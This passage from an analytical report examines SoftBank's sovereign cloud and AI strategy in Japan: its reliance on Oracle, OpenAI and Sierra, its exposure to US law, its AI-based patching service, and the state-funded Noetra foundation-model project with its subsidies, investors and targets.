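The collaboration with Microsoft Japan also uses SoftBank's computing power. But if Microsoft operates the service, customers still depend on an American provider, even though SoftBank owns the machines.

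OpenAI's role is larger. SB OAI Japan, its 50-50 venture with the two SoftBank companies, began on 5 November 2025. It sells Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI's products and installation services, only to companies in Japan. Miyakawa said in February 2025 that the product would connect a customer's own systems and data (SoftBank). That could give an American model access to the kind of internal information SoftBank wants its sovereign cloud to protect.

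SoftBank now lets foreign suppliers handle even call-centre enquiries, which it had reserved for its own models. In July 2026 Miyakawa announced that SoftBank would be the exclusive Japanese distributor for Sierra, whose AI agents talk to customers. In a trial at a SoftBank call centre, Sierra's system resolved 97% of enquiries, according to SoftBank's *Rebuilding Systems for the AI Era* (2026). SoftBank published no result for its own model, Sarashina, on the same calls, although a call centre would have been an easy place to show that it could do the job as well.

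### Can American law reach the Oracle-based cloud?

The Oracle-based cloud does well on two of Miyakawa's four conditions. When it announced the deal, SoftBank (2025) promised that data and systems would be "fully managed and operated within Japan". Data centres in both eastern and western Japan should let customers keep a backup without sending it abroad.

Japanese companies can also operate the platform, because Oracle designed Alloy for partners to run themselves. According to Oracle (2024), Nomura Research Institute, an earlier Japanese partner, operates it independently in its own data centres. SoftBank's staff can therefore handle passwords, customer support and daily maintenance. But Oracle writes the underlying software, including the security fixes SoftBank will need for as long as it uses the platform.

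SoftBank's cloud service is not technologically independent because it relies on Oracle's Alloy platform. SoftBank cannot freely change the platform or be sure of receiving new versions. In return, it gets what an Oracle executive called "the full OCI portfolio" in April 2026, meaning all of Oracle's cloud products (SoftBank, 2026). Developing an equivalent would take SoftBank years, and customers might not wait.

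The legal condition is harder to judge. Oracle's Japanese subsidiary told investors that SoftBank would run data and systems under Japanese jurisdiction, according to Seeking Alpha's *Oracle Corporation Japan (OCLCF) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. That meets Miyakawa's condition as worded, but the CLOUD Act could still apply if Oracle controls the data. An order to Oracle should produce nothing useful if only SoftBank can open the customer's files, but the protection is weaker if Oracle's engineers can connect remotely to fix faults or if Oracle holds the encryption keys. A cautious customer would ask for the contract to cover both remote access and the keys.

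SoftBank itself could face American legal demands for records. American courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, and SoftBank Corp. is setting up a cloud company there. Whether this would expose records in Osaka depends on how SoftBank separates its American and Japanese businesses.

American export controls are a more direct threat, because they do not require anyone to read the data. The US government could stop Oracle from sending updates or Nvidia from selling replacement chips. The existing machines would keep working for a time, but they would gradually become less secure and harder to repair.

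### A warning about cyberattacks

On 14 July 2026, Miyakawa told business customers in Tokyo that "the threat of AI-driven cyberattacks is no longer a hypothetical scenario". He was talking about "cyber models", AI models with some restrictions relaxed by their developers so that the models can search for security weaknesses. Such a model can connect an outdated program, a configuration error and a weak password into a route an attacker could follow. Miyakawa warned that once anyone can download and modify these models, people with no special expertise will be able to carry out sophisticated attacks.

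SoftBank had tested its own systems with OpenAI's cybersecurity technology and found 10,500 vulnerabilities in 700 systems, an average of 15 each. SoftBank and SB OAI Japan then turned the method into a product, Patching as a Service, which finds weaknesses in a customer's software and helps to repair them. Among the first customers, it found about 280 vulnerabilities for every 10 million lines of code. Miyakawa did not say how many of these were serious, so it is unclear how much danger the companies were in.

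He planned to offer the service to 3,000 Japanese companies, with a team of about 1,000 people. By August the team was working with companies that operate critical infrastructure (SoftBank (2026)). A power company's source code and a list of its weaknesses are highly sensitive. By SoftBank's own reasoning about confidential data, this work seems suited to a domestic model on a sovereign cloud, but the service relies on OpenAI.

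Using OpenAI's service to repair software makes good practical sense, because attackers will not wait for Sarashina to catch up and a repaired program stays repaired even if OpenAI later withdraws the service. But software changes constantly, so companies will have to keep checking it. The American restrictions on a new OpenAI model in June 2026 followed a cybersecurity review, so models with cybersecurity skills may be among the first that Japan loses access to.

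### Miyakawa's replies

At the November 2025 briefing where Miyakawa announced the launch of SB OAI Japan, he also promoted the Oracle-based cloud, Sarashina mini and a GPU rental service as sovereign cloud and AI (SoftBank (2025)). Three months later, a questioner asked how the OpenAI venture fitted with the sovereign cloud. SoftBank replied that each had "a different positioning". It said the sovereign cloud would protect Japan's important information, while OpenAI was a global company working towards AI that matches or surpasses people. Again, the summary does not record which executive answered.

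The division is reasonable for a company that writes advertisements with ChatGPT and keeps its medical records on a Japanese cloud, but the patching service does not fit it. SoftBank could reduce the conflict by running OpenAI's models on machines it controls, but it has not said that OpenAI would allow this.

At the November briefing, SoftBank said that the Oracle arrangement would provide "operational and data sovereignty" and that the company hoped to achieve technological sovereignty later. By its own account, its first sovereign cloud does not yet fully meet Miyakawa's definition. This position is easier to defend than a claim of complete independence, but customers who see "sovereign" in the product's name may not notice the difference.

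### What SoftBank stands to earn

Miyakawa's five-year plan, which he presented in May 2026, aims for an operating profit of ¥1.7 trillion and a net profit of ¥700 billion in fiscal 2030. He expects the division that serves businesses to double its profit by then, partly by doubling cloud and AI revenue (SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (2026)). That revenue is already growing faster than the plan requires. It rose 31% in April to June 2026, and Miyakawa expected growth of about 30% a year to continue, which would double it in under three years. In the half-year to September it rose 37%, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%*.

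By May 2026 SoftBank had come to prefer installing the chips itself and renting out finished cloud services, because leasing buildings to large cloud companies brought low margins. It earns more by controlling more of the layers, so its commercial interest here supports greater independence. The incentive is weaker for models and applications, because SoftBank can sell OpenAI's and Sierra's products now, without waiting for Sarashina to match them.

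The profit does not have to come from Japan either. In August 2026 SoftBank said it hoped to finance its American cloud business with loans secured only on the projects. If it could not arrange them, it said, "prioritizing domestic business opportunities is also an option".

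## How does his case fit Japanese government policy?

The Japanese government agrees with Miyakawa that Japan needs domestic models, and in 2026 it began paying for one. SoftBank helped found the company that will build it. But the government has its own reasons and wants the model mainly for robots, whereas SoftBank sells Sarashina for office work and call centres.

### The law, the plan and the subsidies

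Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, mostly promotes AI and contains no penalties. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan. One of its principles is that Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI at home, partly for national security. Miyakawa wants more than this, because Japan could satisfy the principle by training a few models and still use foreign ones for most work.

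The cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the government promises research on energy-efficient foundation models, according to NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the March 2026 plan for the project that Noetra later won. NEDO is a state agency that runs research programmes for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

Public funding for AI developers predates both documents. Since February 2024, NEDO has run GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers obtain computing to train models. METI now uses GENIAC mainly for models specialised in one field. In May 2026, it chose nine projects to prepare manufacturing and other data for AI and two to build models for robots (METI, *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026).

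Another programme helps pay for the computers themselves. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 allows the government to subsidise supplies it designates as critical, which include cloud computing. METI approved up to ¥5.3 billion for SoftBank in 2023 and up to ¥42.1 billion in 2024. Together, these maximum amounts are a little under 30% of the costs Tamba gave for SoftBank's first large Nvidia system and its expansion. So SoftBank had state support for domestic computing before Miyakawa published his definition of sovereign AI.

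Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has since named 17 fields for priority investment. It projects ¥10.5 trillion of public and private investment in physical AI by 2040, according to Asia Times. On 9 February 2026, the day after the ruling party won the election in a landslide, SoftBank said that it sympathised with "economic policies aimed at a strong Japan" and that it considered information and communications the top priority.

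### Where the state's reasons differ

The government shares SoftBank's concern about data. NEDO expects physical AI to learn from Japanese factories and wants a domestic model that companies can train without exposing their records. In a statement for Noetra's launch in July 2026, Miyakawa likewise called it essential that companies can use such data securely within Japan. NEDO also mentions the digital deficit and doubts about continued supply, two of Tamba's arguments, in its outline of the winning project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*.

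NEDO makes the supply argument more carefully than SoftBank does. In March, three months before the American order against Anthropic, it reasoned that demand for a Japanese general-purpose model could depend heavily on other countries' trade controls. Few customers may want a domestic model while foreign ones are easy to get. If a foreign government restricts access, many will want one immediately, but it will be too late to start developing it. A private company would struggle to raise money when demand is so uncertain, and NEDO also thought the GPUs were too expensive for any single Japanese company.

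The energy argument comes almost entirely from the government. Japan produces little of its own energy, and NEDO worried that foreign developers would in effect decide how much electricity Japanese AI consumes, since Japanese developers build their specialised models on foreign ones. The funding may partly explain this emphasis. The state is paying with green transition bonds, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026), so the project needs to help cut emissions.

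METI's estimate of the benefit only weakly supports the case for a domestic model. The ministry's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets a goal of helping to cut about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. METI multiplied Japan's emissions from industry, transport and buildings by the share that AI might save in each, which it put at between 4% and 10% using estimates based on International Energy Agency reports. Those savings would come from using AI in factories, vehicles and buildings, so a foreign model that did the same job would save as much unless it used more electricity.

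Miyakawa's argument about culture hardly appears in NEDO's plan. NEDO wants the model to understand Japanese well, but it does not argue there that foreign models misunderstand Japanese customs.

### How Noetra won the project

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had set up Noetra by April 2026. Each took a stake of more than 10%, and the company planned to seek government support, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). Tamba became its president. NEDO's selection committee met on 3 June. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧* lists the committee's six members. Three were academic researchers, and the others came from the consultancy McKinsey, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

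On 30 June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that Noetra had won together with AIST, a national research institute. Noetra develops the models, while AIST works on the underlying theory with universities and other institutes. The ministry would provide ¥387.3 billion in the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. One table in METI's April document has ¥378.299 billion. Someone probably swapped two digits, since ¥387.299 billion would round to the announced figure.

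The ¥1 trillion figure is a maximum over five years, and Noetra has to pass reviews to keep receiving money. NEDO is commissioning the research, although news reports call the payments subsidies. It normally pays the full cost of research it commissions.

Reports also differ on the number of investors. The Next Web counted 44 in addition to the four founders. The joint announcement of 16 July gives 44 in total and names 42. They include SoftBank's mobile rival Rakuten, the research arm of KDDI, the banks MUFG and Mizuho, and two other developers of Japanese models, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. NTT and Toyota are not on the list.

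| Fiscal year | What Noetra plans to build |
|---|---|
| From 2026 | A reasoning model that understands Japanese well and follows instructions |
| By 2028 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio |
| 2030 | "Real-world Native AI", which also understands space and physical properties |

METI expects Noetra to provide at least one trained model every fiscal year, so the first is due by the end of March 2027. As of early December 2026, Noetra does not appear to have released one. The Next Web gave the date of the first model as fiscal 2027, probably because the announcement refers to the year "ending March 31, 2027", which is fiscal 2026 in Japan. Japanese press reports have described a goal of about a trillion parameters, the size Tamba once hoped Sarashina would reach, but neither NEDO's plan nor the July announcement sets a size.

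### The government's GPUs

Noetra will start by using computers that Japanese providers already operate. It plans to move later to a new system with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Construction should begin in April 2027, and the system should start running in June 2028. SoftBank said in August that the government would own this infrastructure and that SoftBank's data centres would mainly serve its own customers.

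The two may be less separate than that suggests. The government's GPUs will go to Sakai, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), and The Next Web puts the system's power at 140 megawatts. SoftBank's data centre in Sakai is also due to have 140 megawatts. In November 2025, Miyakawa estimated that a site of that size could hold at most 30,000 or 40,000 Rubin GPUs, according to the interpreted *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*.

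These figures suggest that SoftBank may rent data-centre space to the government. If so, the government's system would take up roughly 70% to 90% of the space Miyakawa described, leaving little for SoftBank's own services. But KDDI also has a data centre in Sakai, and the joint announcement names neither the city nor the owner of the building.

Noetra depends on Nvidia. Shinya Kato, an analyst at the research firm IDC, wrote in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) that Japan was entrusting sovereignty over computing to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of its data and models. Kato considered this a position between independence and subordination. Preferred Networks, a Noetra participant, designs AI chips in Japan, but its next generation of chips is due only in 2027 and is intended for inference, so it could not easily replace Nvidia's chips for training.

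### What Miyakawa asked for

At the November 2025 briefing, a questioner compared SoftBank's 10,000 GPUs with South Korea's planned 260,000. Miyakawa said he had heard that South Korea was providing subsidies of about ¥1 trillion, and that Japan "should provide double of that". He added that the government and private companies each had a part to play and that Japan needed a balance between them. He also said he hoped to offer some advice to Takaichi, the new prime minister.

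The remark comes from the interpreted transcript, so the exact wording is uncertain. SoftBank's official summary does not appear to include it and has only milder praise for South Korea's decision. Miyakawa's figure for South Korea's spending was also hearsay. If it was right, Noetra's maximum of ¥1 trillion would equal South Korea's spending and be half of what he wanted from Japan.

In February 2026, SoftBank said it had long called for a domestic model and offered to work with the government if it had the chance. Two months later, it co-founded Noetra.

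By August SoftBank's management felt that public-private investment in physical AI had "finally begun", though Miyakawa may not have given that answer himself. In his own July statement for Noetra, he promised to support the company with "AI infrastructure and other resources", but did not say whether Noetra would pay for them.

### Is ¥1 trillion enough?

¥1 trillion is probably not enough to build a model that rivals the best American ones. At the exchange rates in press reports, it is about $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. SoftBank Group plans to spend two and a half times that much a year on OpenAI's products alone. OpenAI's main site in Texas has more than eight times the planned power of Noetra's system. When Noetra's system opens in 2028, Nvidia will probably be selling faster chips.

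The government replies that Noetra is not trying to compete with OpenAI. Akazawa wants Japan to use data from manufacturing, elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where he thinks it has an advantage. METI's first goal is also modest: to roughly match the basic performance of the open-weight models Japanese companies commonly use now. After that, it wants the model to handle more kinds of data.

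Noetra has a better chance of reaching that goal. Kato judged it technically sound because Tamba led the development of Sarashina and the head of Preferred Networks oversees the joint research. Noetra's planned system should also have at least 30 times the theoretical performance of ABCI 3.0, which Kato called Japan's leading AI computing platform.

Even if Noetra succeeds, Japanese companies will at first have a model no better than ones they can already download. The early benefits would be a team that knows how to train large models and some protection if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. But a company choosing a model for its factory next year has little reason to wait for Noetra's.

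Foreign competitors are strong in robotics too. In the same week as Noetra's launch, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on Cosmos and Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's open models for robots, according to IDC. All three have invested in Noetra. Nvidia, which supplies Noetra's chips, may therefore also be its most serious competitor.

### Who benefits from the public money?

SoftBank stands to gain a good deal. Its engineers will work on a larger model than it could afford alone, and it may earn money by supplying computing power before 2028. It will also get an early look at a technology it wants to sell. Miyakawa had publicly called for large subsidies, so it is fair to ask whether the state is paying for something SoftBank would otherwise have had to finance itself.

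The terms limit this advantage. The state will own the expensive computers, and NEDO wants Noetra to publish the trained parameters within Japan while the project is running. Rivals could then adapt the model without buying anything from SoftBank. Noetra's first product, a Japanese reasoning model, could also take customers from Sarashina.

NEDO will ask outside experts to test the models every year and decide whether the project should continue. METI also plans to check progress quarterly and promises to publish the results of its main reviews, without commercial secrets. These reviews will matter only if the government is prepared to stop funding the project, which will be difficult once it has bought 27,500 GPUs.

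One of METI's targets is too easy to meet. By fiscal 2030, it wants at least 80% of companies deploying physical AI to rely on Noetra's models in some way, but it counts only companies that receive a certain level of state support. The government could reach 80% by requiring companies to use the models in return for that support, even if none would otherwise choose them.

Other Japanese developers have backed the project. NEC's president, Takayuki Morita, said in the joint announcement that unique Japanese models were critical for economic security. Preferred Networks called a secure domestic model "a critical step" towards greater industrial competitiveness. Both companies take part in Noetra, so their support is unsurprising.

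The magazine FACTA was much more hostile. In the headline of *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), it predicted only regret for the national project and pointed to the difficulty of reconciling 44 investors' interests.

### From language to robots

Japan's earlier attempts at a national chatbot attracted few users, according to The Next Web. Tamba told Reuters that physical AI was a "last chance" for Japan. The government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040 and to win more than 30% of the world market for physical AI, worth about ¥20 trillion. METI took its forecast of that market from McKinsey, and any forecast that far ahead is uncertain.

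The change of direction supports SoftBank's argument about manufacturing know-how, but it is less useful to the hospital that wants to summarise patient records or the bank worried about a "sleeping account". Both need a good language model, and Noetra treats language as the first stage of a project whose main purpose is to run machines.

Data for robots is also slow to collect. Another GENIAC project, which began in October 2026, is developing a two-legged humanoid for warehouses and factories, and a model that turns images and sound into the robot's movements. Its developers plan to have 10,000 hours of data from 30 robots by August 2027, and 150,000 hours from 200 robots by September 2029, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. They hope to start selling the robot in fiscal 2030.

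Noetra could move faster if its investors supplied records from their own factories, but Kato doubted they would do so readily. Three of them, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, are competing machine-tool makers, and a machine-tool maker's records contain some of its most valuable secrets. Kato thought the investors would first need firm rules on where Noetra stores the data and who can see it. Even then, each investor might press for a model suited to its own products, and Noetra could end up with one that was "optimal for no one".
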